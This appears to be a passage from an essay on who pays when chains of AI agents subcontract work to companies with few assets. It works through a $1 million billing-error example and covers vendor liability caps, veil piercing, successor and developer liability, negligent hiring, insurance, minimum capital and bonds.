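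AB 316 also doesn't help a buyer collect from a vendor that has no money. Two proposals would direct claims towards companies more likely to be able to pay. Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the agent that assigns the work is primarily responsible, though the developer could rebut this with evidence. Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Claims against developers and owners also face obstacles under current law.

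Kolt also describes one way the law could make solvent defendants scarcer. An agent with special skills must meet a higher standard of care. If courts applied a similar rule to AI agents built for a particular field, companies such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building them and leave the work to companies with less money. A buyer would then have a stronger claim against a company less able to pay it.

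### What vendors' standard terms leave

Even a first vendor with plenty of money may owe the buyer very little under its contract. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* (2025) apply to customers who sign up online for Devin, an AI agent that writes software. They cap Cognition's total liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous six months and exclude several categories of loss, including lost revenue, lost data, security breaches and the cost of replacement services. A vendor with these terms in the billing example could argue that it owed the buyer nothing, because the $1 million the buyer failed to charge is lost revenue.

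The buyer might not even be able to establish a breach. Cognition provides the service "as is" and does not promise that its results will be accurate or free of errors. For downtime, its separate service agreement offers a credit of 1% of the month's fees for each 1% by which availability falls short, and lets the customer leave after repeated failures. Cognition calls these the customer's only remedies. Larger customers can negotiate their own contracts, so these terms apply to the buyers with the least bargaining power.

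OpenAI's agreement caps liability at twelve months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and certain promises to cover third-party claims. The customer is responsible for checking that the results are accurate enough for its purpose. OpenAI accepts no responsibility for services that other companies offer through its own. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records the same exceptions to the cap in a version dated January 2026.

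Other AI companies have similar clauses. Cohere also caps liability at twelve months' fees, and Anthropic excludes lost profits, according to ConductAtlas. Cognition's July 2026 terms for its coding tool Windsurf limit liability to the greater of six months' fees or $100, so ConductAtlas notes that a customer on the free tier could recover $100. Companies outside AI use such clauses too. ConductAtlas found limits on liability at 252 of the 343 platforms it tracks, many of which do not sell AI agents.

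These companies mostly sell tools, not finished billing conversions, but a first vendor that builds its service on their tools has to decide what to promise its own customers. If it accepts liability for $1 million and its supplier owes it a few thousand dollars, the vendor bears the difference. The cheapest way to avoid this is to copy the supplier's cap into its own contract, which shifts the loss to the buyer.

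American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses unless the vendor's conduct was much worse than ordinary carelessness. English law is stricter about caps in standard terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, such a cap must be reasonable, and a court must consider what resources the vendor could expect to have and whether it could have bought insurance. A rich vendor would therefore struggle to justify a cap that might be reasonable for a company with $40,000. But the Act may not apply if the contract specifies foreign law. Cognition's online terms specify New York law, and OpenAI's agreement puts British customers under Irish law.

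### How much of the $1 million comes back

Suppose the buyer paid the first vendor $100,000. The vendor used $20,000 of this to pay the first subcontractor, which paid the second subcontractor $5,000. The first subcontractor has $200,000 in assets. Suppose also that each company is liable to the one that hired it, and that there are no legal costs, other creditors or direct claims against the subcontractors.

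The amount the buyer collects is the smallest of its loss, the cap in its contract and the money the first vendor can find:

R₁ = min(L, C₁, A₁ + R₂)

Here L is the buyer's loss, C₁ is the cap, A₁ is the first vendor's assets and R₂ is what the vendor recovers from the first subcontractor. R₂ comes from the same calculation one link down the chain, except that the vendor can claim only what it owes the buyer.

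| First vendor | Subcontractors' contracts | Buyer collects | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million in assets, no cap | Capped at their price | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| $5 million in assets, capped at its price | Capped at their price | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| $5 million in assets, lost revenue excluded | Any | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| $25,000 in assets, no cap | No caps | $265,000 | $735,000 |
| $25,000 in assets, no cap | Capped at their price | $45,000 | $955,000 |

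A buyer can recover less from a rich vendor whose liability is capped than from a vendor with few assets and no cap. The $265,000 includes everything all three companies own, because the first vendor can pass the claim down to the first subcontractor, which can pass it to the second. The buyer would be unlikely to recover all of it. If the first vendor went bankrupt, someone would have to bring the vendor's claim against the first subcontractor, and the vendor's other creditors would share the proceeds.

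Caps also change how carefully the first vendor chooses its subcontractors. In the earlier model, $8,000 of extra care reduced the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. After recovering $20,000 from the first subcontractor, a vendor with no cap loses $980,000 from a failure. Insisting on the safer check would save it $39,200 on average, so it pays the $8,000. A vendor with a cap loses only $80,000, so the safer check would save it just $3,200 on average, and it does not pay. If the first subcontractor had no cap, the capped vendor would recover its whole $100,000 and, apart from its reputation, have no financial reason to care who did the checking.

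### What the buyer can secure in advance

Gabison and Xian argue that once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable by default, the companies that provide AI and those that use it should divide the risks by contract. A buyer that signs before then has even more reason to specify who pays.

The simplest protection is to pay only after the work passes an agreed test. Until then the buyer holds up to $100,000, and the vendor has to sue if they disagree. This works well for faults that appear quickly, but undercharging may take months to notice, and by then the vendor has its money. The buyer could keep back 10% for a year, but that would cover only $10,000 of a $1 million loss.

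Escrow can protect more than the price. The vendor deposits money with a third party, which returns it if no fault appears by an agreed date. Suppose the buyer hired the $40,000 company directly and its owner deposited $210,000. The company would then have $250,000 to lose, and in the earlier model its chance of failure would fall from 5% to 2%. The combined cost of care and expected losses would fall from $51,000 to $24,000 a job. The owner also could not keep the deposit by closing the company.

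Tying up $210,000 in escrow for twelve months at 10% a year costs $21,000, which uses up most of the $27,000 saving. The total of $45,000 is also far more than the $19,000 it costs to have a solvent vendor do the job carefully. Escrow makes more sense when faults appear within weeks, or when no solvent vendor will take the work.

A parent guarantee commits another company in the vendor's group to pay if the vendor does not, so the buyer can claim from that company under a contract, without veil piercing. The guarantor must own substantial assets. The guarantee should also cover more than the vendor's capped debt, because a guarantee of a $100,000 obligation is normally worth $100,000. An owner may have good reasons to refuse a guarantee, but the buyer then knows that its own money is at risk rather than the owner's.

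Buyers can also demand a say over subcontractors. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* gives a customer 30 days to object when OpenAI adds a company that will process the customer's personal data, and either side may end the agreement if they cannot resolve the objection. That process is far too slow for agents that hire one another in seconds. Buyers there would need to set rules in advance, such as minimum assets for subcontractors or a ban on further subcontracting, and have software check them before each hire.

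Large buyers already pass some duties down the chain. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) set out the safeguards that its subcontractors must apply to every system and process that handles confidential data. A subcontractor owes the duty in such a clause only to the company it signed with, so a buyer further up needs its own promise from the subcontractor. English construction projects often use such promises, known as collateral warranties. But a direct promise from the second subcontractor is still worth only $40,000. A buyer that approved that subcontractor by name may also find it harder to argue that the first vendor chose badly.

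The most useful clause makes a solvent first vendor liable for every subcontractor's work as if it were its own, with liability capped near the buyer's likely loss. The buyer then has only one company to investigate and sue, and must prove only that the result was wrong, not which agent was at fault. The vendor will charge for this, and an informed buyer should be willing to pay for solvency. A buyer with too little bargaining power to change the vendor's standard terms will not get the clause, even if it offers to pay more.

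### Losses these contracts do not cover

A leak of the billing records would be harder to put right than undercharging. If customers were undercharged, the buyer can send corrected bills or claim compensation, but it cannot make leaked account details private again. A court can order a company to delete its copies, but that helps only if the company still exists and nobody else has the data.

Standard terms give the buyer especially weak protection against security breaches. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer can claim indirect losses such as lost profits if OpenAI fails to maintain the promised security, but the cap of twelve months' fees still applies unless the failure amounted to gross negligence or worse. Cognition's online terms make the company responsible for a security breach only if it was grossly negligent, and leave the customer to notify the people affected. They also forbid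 customers to process bank account and credit card numbers with the service, so a buyer whose billing records contained those numbers could itself have broken the contract. Removing the numbers before sending the records to the vendor protects the buyer better than any claim for damages.

The second subcontractor charges $5,000 for a check that could cost the buyer $1 million if it fails. In the model, even a careful check fails 1% of the time, so full liability would cost a solvent company $10,000 on average, twice its fee. No such company would accept those terms. The buyer can pay several times more for the check or reduce the possible loss, for example by running the old and new billing systems side by side for a month and comparing the bills.

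A solvent first vendor can also run out of money if the same fault affects many of its customers. The vendor with $5 million could easily cover the buyer's $1 million loss. But if it had used the same faulty check for 20 customers, and each lost $1 million, it would owe $20 million and could pay each only $250,000.

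## Reaching the owners and suppliers behind an empty company

Suppose the buyer gets past the obstacles to a direct claim and wins a $1 million judgment against the second subcontractor. The subcontractor pays its last $40,000. To collect any of the remaining $960,000, the buyer needs a legal basis for making someone else pay, such as the subcontractor's owner, a new company that has taken over its work, or the developer of the AI model it used.

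### Piercing the veil

A court that pierces the veil makes an owner pay the company's debts despite limited liability. The tests vary between American states, but a claimant usually has to show that the owner did not treat the company as separate and that limited liability would protect a fraud or something close to one. For example, an owner who paid household bills from the company's account would be at risk. Statutes give little guidance, so the decision rests almost entirely with judges.

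Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, collected the reported American decisions up to 1985 and found that courts had pierced the veil in 40% of 1,583 cases. They pierced it in about half the cases against companies with a single owner, and in none of the nine cases against companies with public shareholders. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015) applied much the same method to 198 cases from 2006 to 2014 and found a rate of 35%. Pooling these 198 cases with two earlier samples gave 662 cases since 1986 and a rate of 32.5%.

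Thompson's most surprising result was that claimants with a contract did better than victims of torts, which are wrongs such as negligence that don't depend on a contract. Courts pierced in 42% of contract cases and 31% of tort cases, even though tort victims never had the chance to ask for a guarantee. The pooled later cases show a similar gap, 31% against 21%. Misrepresentation explains part of the gap, because people who make contracts are easier to lie to and courts nearly always pierce when they find it, but Thompson still found a gap after removing those cases. Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) counted fraud claims separately and found that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims, and fraud claims more often than either. His overall rate was also higher, at 48.5% of 2,908 cases, according to *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons. The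 buyer's claim against the second subcontractor has features of both contract and tort, so neither ranking is much help in judging its chances.

Reported decisions are also an unrepresentative sample, because most disputes settle and few trial rulings come with a written opinion. In *Disputing Limited Liability*, Boyd and Hoffman (2010) instead used court records to follow 690 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2005. Claimants won only about 10% of the veil-piercing motions on the merits, or 20% including cases in which the defendant never responded. But they got something in nearly 78% of the lawsuits, counting every settlement reached while the piercing claim was still pending. That figure overstates the claim's effect, since some of those cases would have settled for the same amount without it.

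An owner who abandons a company may not defend it in court, which can help the claimant. A lawyer at a Chicago firm that represents unions told Boyd and Hoffman that the firm files dozens of benefit-plan claims a month against very small employers and expects them not to appear. The resulting judgment lets the firm demand information about assets and take money from the owners' wages. He thought owners were more likely to settle after that. This works only if the claimant knows who the owner is and can reach their income.

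Too little capital in the company may be a weaker ground for piercing than the case counts suggest. In the pooled cases, courts pierced in 88% of those where they found too little capital, but they made that finding in only 15% of all cases. A judge who has already decided to pierce also has good reason to list whatever counts against the owner. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Che and Spier mention, a New York court refused to pierce on this ground alone, although the owner had divided his taxis among separate companies. In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil*, Gevurtz (2025) examined over 300 recent decisions that pierced. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owner deceived creditors or improperly took assets out of the company.

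The second subcontractor's owner may have done neither. The company could have kept proper accounts, described itself truthfully and never had more than $40,000. AI agents make it cheaper to comply with the rules, because they can keep separate books, record every decision and stop the owner from paying private bills from the company's account.

In the earlier model, even a small random chance of piercing would make the owner more careful. If the owner has $300,000 in personal savings and a court would reach those savings one time in ten, the average amount at stake rises from $40,000 to $70,000. The company then spends about $1,650 on care instead of $1,000, and its failure rate falls from 5% to 3.8%. If courts pierced one time in three, the failure rate would be 2.7%. But piercing is not random, and an owner who can avoid it by telling the truth and leaving the company's money alone has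 no added reason to test the work.

Reaching an owner is even harder in Texas, where a claimant with a contract must generally show that the owner used the company to commit actual fraud, mainly for the owner's direct personal benefit. In one dispute over a $29 million deal to buy 49% of an online eyewear company, the money never arrived. The Texas Business Court dismissed the veil-piercing claim but let a fraud claim continue, according to SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard*.

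### Money that has left the company

Creditors can also try to recover what the company gave away. Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, which lets a creditor undo a transfer made to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. Courts infer this intent from circumstances, such as a payment to a sister company just after someone threatened to sue. A creditor can undo some transfers without proving intent, if the company got too little in return and was insolvent or was left with unreasonably few assets for its business. The usual time limit is four years.

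If the owner moves the last $40,000 to a sister company after the buyer complains, the buyer has a strong case for recovering it. The buyer has a weaker claim to profits the owner took out earlier, say $200,000 over two years, and would have to argue that $40,000 was never enough for a company doing this work. In *In re Xonics Photochemical* (1988), a federal appeals court held that an uncertain debt should count at its amount multiplied by its probability. By that method, a 5% chance of owing $1 million counts as a $50,000 debt, which is more than the company's $40,000, so the company would be insolvent while the risk on even one job remained open. But the buyer would need evidence for the 5%, and a judge might hesitate to apply a test that many small firms would fail.

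Even complete success would bring the total to only $240,000. There seem to be no studies of how often such claims succeed comparable to those on veil piercing. An owner who moves money quickly makes these claims more expensive, because the buyer may need to trace each transfer and sue each recipient. In a bankruptcy, a trustee can do this for all the creditors, who then share the proceeds. If the owner just stops using the company, the buyer has to pay to trace the money or to force the company into bankruptcy.

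The buyer may discover that the owner is already doing the same work under a new name. A company that acquires another's assets does not normally take on its debts, but American courts recognise four main exceptions, known as successor liability. The new company is liable for the old company's debts if it agreed to be, if the sale was really a merger, if the parties arranged the sale to escape the debts, or if it is a "mere continuation" of the old company. To prove a continuation, a claimant usually has to show that the two companies had the same owners and managers.

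These rules suit a factory or a shop, where the new company holds something the old one gave up. An owner who copies an AI-run vendor might transfer nothing. The old company can keep its software, or may only have borrowed it from the owner, and the new company can rent its own computing. A judge could still treat the new company as a continuation of the old one, because the same person owns both and both run on the same instructions. Identical instructions and tests might even be better evidence than the shared yards and telephone numbers that exposed chameleon hauliers. But the buyer would probably see them only if a court ordered the new company to disclose them, so the buyer would first have to suspect the right company. If that company also has $40,000, finding it adds at most that much to what the buyer recovers.

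### The people who run it

Limited liability does not protect people from claims over their own wrongs. A lorry driver who injures someone at work is personally liable, even if the haulage company is liable too. Careless office work does not always make the person responsible liable in the same way, at least in England. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), a company had given customers negligent financial projections, and the House of Lords held that its managing director was not liable because he had not personally taken on responsibility to them. An owner who leaves all the negotiating to AI agents and never speaks to a customer seems even less likely to be held liable.

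An owner who lies to customers loses this protection. If an owner tells customers that a person reviews every check when nobody does, the owner is personally liable for fraud. The same should apply to an owner who knowingly lets an agent make that false claim, although the customer then has to prove what the owner knew.

Criminal law can deter people who have no money to lose. Shavell argued in a 1985 article that prison is worth its cost mainly when fines and damages cannot deter the offender, which fits the owner of a company with few assets. But the law punishes dishonesty much more readily than poor work. Fraud and hiding assets from a bankruptcy court are federal crimes in the United States, while failing to test a data conversion is not normally a crime. A court can also order someone convicted of fraud to repay the victims, but they can recover only what the offender has.

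Some countries have laws aimed at owners who close one company and open another. In Britain, a director of a company that went into insolvent liquidation generally commits an offence by running another under the same or a similar name within five years, and can become personally liable for the new company's debts. This stops an owner from keeping the old company's reputation while leaving its creditors unpaid. An unrelated name avoids the ban, though, and the owner of a disposable vendor may be glad to drop the old one. In 2020, Australia made it an offence to keep company property from creditors by disposing of it for less than it is worth. An owner who copies the company's software and leaves the original in place could argue that the company has not disposed of any property.

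### Shareholders and lenders

Legislators could make owners liable without requiring proof that they did anything wrong. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed this for torts in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). A shareholder with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the damages the company could not pay. Investors would therefore not need to know how rich the other shareholders were, and the share price would fall if the company took risks it could not pay for. Liability would fall on whoever held the shares when the claim was filed, when managers learned that a claim was very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor, whichever came first, so owners could not escape by closing the company early.

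Until 1931, California had a broader rule that made shareholders liable for a proportionate share of the company's debts, including contract debts. Companies there evidently still found investors, but Thompson notes that it is uncertain how often creditors used the rule.

The second subcontractor's only owner would owe the whole $960,000. An owner with $300,000 in savings would have $340,000 at stake, including the company's assets, and the failure rate in the model would fall from 5% to 1.7%. If the owner had no savings, they would have no more reason to take care than before. Joseph Grundfest raised a similar objection for public companies in 1992, arguing that the riskiest shares would end up with investors whom American courts could not reach.

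The buyer might not benefit anyway, because Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for contract claims. A court would have to decide whether a loss that began with a contract two links up the chain counts as a tort.

Making lenders liable would add a defendant with money, but it can also make loans more expensive, leaving the borrower with less to lose and so less reason to take care, as in the taxi example. Rohan Pitchford made this objection in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995).

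In the billing example, suppose a bank has made a safe loan to the second subcontractor, and a new law makes the bank pay up to $200,000 of any loss the company cannot cover. To break even, the bank would have to collect about $13,000 more each time the work succeeded. That would leave the owner with about $27,000 to lose instead of $40,000, and the failure rate would rise from 5% to about 6%. But after a failure, the injured party would collect $240,000 instead of $40,000.

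Pitchford suggested making lenders liable for only part of the harm. His result is weaker if the lender can see how carefully the company works, because it can then refuse to lend until the company improves its testing. Che and Spier report that some of his main findings do not hold in a later model by Lewis and Sappington (2001), which gives lenders more ways to control the borrower. A more basic problem is that AI-run vendors may have no lender, because they cost so little to start.

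### Developers and other suppliers

The developer of the subcontractor's AI model may have far more money than anyone else involved. California's AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the AI, but a claimant still has to show that the developer is liable.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argued for making it easier to hold AI developers liable. He would have courts treat training and using the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that developers would be strictly liable for the harm it did. He is mainly concerned with disasters so large that even a rich developer would be judgment-proof. He would therefore allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that show a system could have caused a disaster, so that the developer would pay for the risk while it still could.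 If a system were likely to cause 1,000 such accidents for every disaster with $100 billion in unpayable damage, a court would add about $100 million to the award for each accident. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

Weil's proposals would do little for the buyer. A missed billing fault doesn't suggest a risk of catastrophe, and strict liability for dangerous activities normally covers injuries and property damage rather than financial loss alone. If the subcontractor ran a free model on rented computers, it may also be hard to find a developer worth suing.

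Product liability is a more obvious route to a developer, but American courts have usually treated standalone software as a service rather than a product (Haykel, 2025). Even for cars, which are clearly products, no American jury found Tesla liable for a crash involving Autopilot until August 2025. Haykel's paper, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, also discusses giving AI companies immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and more disclosure. That might prevent some failures, but it could also protect the only defendant able to pay for the failures that still happen.

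Herbosch would make more use of existing product law by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under American law, a company is strictly liable for manufacturing defects, while someone claiming a design defect usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. But the economic loss rule generally applies to product liability too, so the buyer would still recover nothing this way.

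The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it may presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can turn to the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. The directive also allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of companies that are insolvent or no longer exist.

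The directive excludes the billing buyer because the buyer is a company. It also excludes several kinds of loss that individuals may suffer when a vendor's software goes wrong.

| Harm from defective software | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A company undercharges its customers | No. Companies cannot claim, and the loss is purely financial |
| A customer overpays because of a wrong bill | No. The loss is purely financial |
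| A customer's private details leak | Not the loss of privacy itself, but possibly psychological harm that a doctor recognises |
| A self-employed plumber loses business records | No. It excludes data used for professional purposes |
| Someone pays to restore deleted family photographs | Yes |
| Someone suffers a physical injury | Yes |

The directive does not cover services as such, so it might not cover the second subcontractor's report on the figures even if it covers the software used to produce the report. It also exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside any business. A company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for defects in it, but that may leave an injured person with a claim against a company that has only $40,000. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, including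 claims by companies, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Making whoever hired the company pay

The companies further up the chain chose to use the second subcontractor, directly or indirectly, and they may have money. Alan Sykes's *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) examines this kind of liability for employers and their workers. If a worker can pay for accidents and bargaining is easy, it matters little which of them the law makes liable, because wages adjust to reflect who bears the risk. If the worker cannot pay, making the employer liable means the business bears a cost it would otherwise escape, which gives the employer a reason to choose better workers, supervise them or take on less dangerous jobs.

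The same reasoning applies to a subcontractor with few assets. But vicarious liability usually covers only the acts of employees, so a claimant may instead try to show that the company that hired the subcontractor chose it carelessly.

In May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) unanimously revived one such claim, *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*. A lorry had hit Shawn Montgomery's truck while it was stopped at the roadside, severely injuring him. He sued the driver, the haulier and C.H. Robinson, the broker that had arranged the delivery (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*, 2026). A freight broker keeps the difference between what its customer pays and what the haulier charges, much as the first vendor does when it passes work down the chain. Montgomery argued that the broker knew, or should have known, that the haulier was dangerous, because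 the federal regulator had given the haulier a poor safety rating.

The Court held that federal trucking law did not block the claim, but it did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been careless. Justice Kavanaugh, in a concurrence that Justice Alito joined, called the case close and suggested limits on brokers' liability, including reasonable checks on hauliers, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026).

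A disposable vendor can defeat those checks because its bad record stays with its old name. But software can check a vendor's age, owners and past lawsuits in seconds, so a court may be less willing to excuse a company that hired a vendor without looking. A missing record might then count as a warning when the job could cause a large loss.

The law less clearly requires a company to choose a contractor that can pay. In *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1977), a federal appeals court predicted that New Jersey would make a property developer liable for using a contractor without enough money or insurance, but other courts have mostly declined to follow it. The duty the Supreme Court relied on in *Montgomery* also concerns work that risks physical harm, as the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d* (2026) notes, and a billing check carries no such risk.

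Even if courts extended these rules to billing checks, their effect would depend heavily on who suffered the loss. Suppose a failed check costs the buyer's customers $1 million, and the buyer itself hired the subcontractor. If only the subcontractor is liable, the customers collect $40,000 and bear the rest. The buyer loses nothing and saves $16,000 by choosing the thin company over a solvent one. If the buyer is also liable and can pay, the customers collect in full. The buyer then bears the thin company's average shortfall of $48,000 a job, so it does better to pay the extra $16,000 for a solvent company.

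When the loss is the buyer's own, the buyer already bears that $48,000. Making it liable for the companies it uses would not compensate it, because it would owe the damages to itself. Liability would also add little incentive, since a buyer that understands the risk already has good reason to pay for the solvent vendor. Moving liability up to the buyer therefore protects outsiders, but the buyer can be compensated only if someone else, such as the first vendor, is both liable and able to pay.

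A duty to choose carefully can leave the buyer worse off. In many American states, a court reduces the damages for negligence if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss. Suppose the buyer approved the second subcontractor without checking it, and a court finds the buyer 30% at fault. On a negligence claim, the buyer could then recover at most $700,000 of its $1 million loss, even from a first vendor that could pay the full amount.

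## Insurance, bonds and minimum capital

After a failure, the buyer in the billing example has to look for somebody who can pay. Insurance, bonds and capital requirements are ways to make sure the money is there before the work starts.

### Why a company with little to lose does not insure

Liability insurance pays the damages that a vendor owes to others. If the company with $40,000 bought $1 million of cover, $960,000 of it would be for damages the company could not have paid itself, so about 96% of the premium would protect the agent's buyer rather than the company. If the insurer charged exactly the expected cost of claims and could see how carefully the company worked, the insured company would do best to spend $9,000 on care and $10,000 on the premium. That totals $19,000, compared with $3,000 if it worked uninsured.

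Proposition 2 of Shavell's 1986 paper concerns when owners buy insurance under strict liability. An owner who cares only about average outcomes never insures against a loss larger than the company's assets. An owner who dislikes risk buys no insurance if the company's assets are below a critical level, and full cover if they are above it. If the insurer cannot see how careful the company is, the critical level is higher, and owners who do insure buy only partial cover. An owner who spreads money across ten small companies has less reason to worry about risk, because one failure takes only a tenth of the money.

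Under a negligence rule, no vendor in the model buys insurance, because any vendor can avoid liability by taking enough care. Shavell adds that vendors might insure if they were unsure how much care a court would require. Courts have hardly begun to settle that for AI agents, so some well-funded vendors will probably buy insurance.

Companies often buy insurance because their customers ask for it, and the model leaves this out. A solvent first vendor could refuse to hire any subcontractor without a current policy, and the company with $40,000 would then have to buy insurance or lose the work.

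### Making cover compulsory

Legislators can require cover, as most American states do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied the usual form of such laws, in which a company's assets and cover together must reach a set amount. The effect depends mainly on whether the insurer can see how much care the company takes. For the company with $40,000, under strict liability and with fair premiums, the results are:

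| Requirement | Care it buys | Chance of failure | Vendor's expected cost | Buyer's expected unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 5% | $3,000 | $48,000 |
| $1 million of cover, insurer sees care | $9,000 | 1% | $19,000 | $0 |
| $1 million of cover, insurer cannot see care | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $0 |
| $250,000 of assets and cover, insurer sees care | $4,000 | 2% | $9,000 | $15,000 |
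| $250,000 of assets and cover, insurer cannot see care | $600 | 6.2% | $16,100 | $46,400 |

If the insurer can observe the company's precautions, it can reduce the premium by a dollar for every dollar they take off the expected loss. The company then behaves as if it had $1 million of its own. It also turns down jobs worth less than $19,000 after ordinary costs, because the premium makes it pay for the risk it creates.

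If the insurer cannot observe how much care a fully insured company takes, the company pays the same premium whatever it does and loses nothing when its work fails, so it takes no care. The fair premium rises to $100,000, which the company could not pay out of $40,000 unless its customer paid in advance. Care and expected losses would then total almost twice as much as without insurance.

In the last row of the table, a failure would still take everything the company owns, but the company has already paid a premium of about $13,800 and has only about $26,200 left to lose. It therefore takes less care than before and fails more often. The buyer's average unpaid loss falls by about $1,600 a job, while the vendor's costs, which the buyer presumably ends up paying, rise by about $13,000.

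Liability insurance also pays only what the vendor legally owes. If the second subcontractor's contract caps damages at its $5,000 fee, a claim under that contract brings in $5,000, even if the subcontractor's policy covers up to $1 million. Under a negligence rule, a careful vendor owes nothing, so its premium falls to zero and the buyer still bears the remaining $10,000 of expected loss.

Shavell's 2005 paper argues that compulsory insurance tends to do more harm than good when the people harmed are the firm's own customers, because informed customers already pay more for safer work. This argument against requiring vendors to insure applies fairly well to a buyer choosing its first vendor, provided the buyer can find out about the vendor's assets and care. It applies badly to the second subcontractor, which the buyer did not choose, so the case for compulsory cover is stronger further down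 the chain.

The buyer can also take out its own insurance. Shavell points out that insurance may compensate victims more cheaply than lawsuits do, citing a 2002 study in which American claimants received 42% of what defendants paid out. A fair premium for the buyer would be about $50,000 a job if the thin company does the check and $10,000 if a careful company does it. If the insurer asked who was doing the work, the buyer would have a good reason to find out.

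### Requiring a minimum level of assets

A law could instead forbid companies to take on certain work unless they own enough to pay for the harm it might cause. General company law rarely requires a minimum amount of capital, and Delaware requires none. A minimum keeps out the vendors that would take the least care, and it does not weaken incentives to take care, as insurance can. But it gives no new reason to be careful to a vendor that already meets it. Unless someone keeps checking, an owner could also put $250,000 in the company's account for the first check and withdraw it a week later.

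The main drawback of the rule is that it prevents good work. An accountant might set up a company with $40,000 and, out of professional pride, spend the full $9,000 on every check. A $250,000 minimum would put that company out of business, even though its work fails only 1% of the time. The rule can also block careless vendors that are worth hiring. If a job is worth $60,000 after ordinary costs and nobody better is available, hiring the company that spends $1,000 on care still produces $9,000 more than it costs.

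For this reason, the best minimum in Shavell's model is always lower than the loss a vendor could cause. In the billing example, a vendor with $900,000 spends almost $8,500 on care. The combined cost of its care and expected losses is only about $28 a job above the ideal. Excluding this vendor would prevent almost no harm and could lose valuable work.

Compulsory insurance shuts out fewer vendors than a minimum asset requirement, because a vendor needs only enough money for the premium, not the whole loss. The accountant could afford $10,000 for full cover but could not find $1 million. Shavell proves that if insurers can observe how much care a vendor takes, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement. If they cannot, insurance has the advantage where care does little to reduce the risk, and an asset requirement has the advantage where care reduces it a lot.

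### Bonds

A bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that a vendor forfeits if it fails to do what it promised. The vendor's owner can't withdraw a cash bond along with the company's other assets, because somebody else holds the money.

A company that can lose only its $250,000 cash bond behaves like the earlier vendor with $250,000 in assets. Under strict liability, it spends $4,000 on care and fails 2% of the time. Under negligence (leaving aside the causation defence), the bond is just large enough to make the full $9,000 of care worthwhile.

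The buyer is better off under negligence, even though it gets none of the bond when a careful vendor fails. Those failures cost it an average of $10,000 a job. Under strict liability, the buyer collects the bond after every failure but still loses an average of $15,000 a job, because the vendor fails twice as often and the bond covers only a quarter of the loss.

A cash bond ties up money, as escrow does. If capital costs 10% a year, a $250,000 bond costs the vendor $25,000 a year, or $250 per job if it covers 100 jobs. At a 2% failure rate, however, two of those jobs would fail in an average year, and the first claim could use up the whole bond. Unless the vendor had to refill it before continuing work, the second claimant would then get nothing, and the vendor would have nothing to lose on its unfinished jobs.

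Many companies would buy a bond from a surety, which pays the claimant and then demands the money back from the company. This is closer to a loan than to insurance, because the surety does not expect to bear the loss. If the company has only $40,000, the surety can recover no more than that. The buyer is better protected, but the company has no more to lose than before. A surety aware of this will ask for collateral or for the owner's personal promise to repay. An owner with $210,000 in savings who signs such a promise puts those savings at stake along with the company's $40,000, for a total of $250,000.

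### What happened when Texas required bonds

Texas oil and gas producers must plug their wells when they stop using them. If a producer goes bankrupt first, the state may have to plug the wells. In June 2001 Texas passed a law that required producers to post bonds. Boomhower (2019) measured what followed in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*. Many producers were tiny. In the years before the requirement took effect, a fifth had annual revenue below about $26,600, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”*.

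The state's regulator, the Railroad Commission, assigns each producer a month in which to renew its licence. The bond requirement took effect at each firm's first renewal in or after March 2002, so some firms had to post bonds almost a year before others. Firms could not choose their month, and those with early and late renewals were similar in size. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already needed a bond with the output of those that did not yet need one.

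The requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry by 5 to 7 percentage points. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in the year it took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. The exit rate for the largest fifth hardly changed, at about 7%. Output fell by about 5% among the smaller four-fifths of firms, but much of the production moved to other companies. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 12.8% of the most productive leases changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in nearby years.

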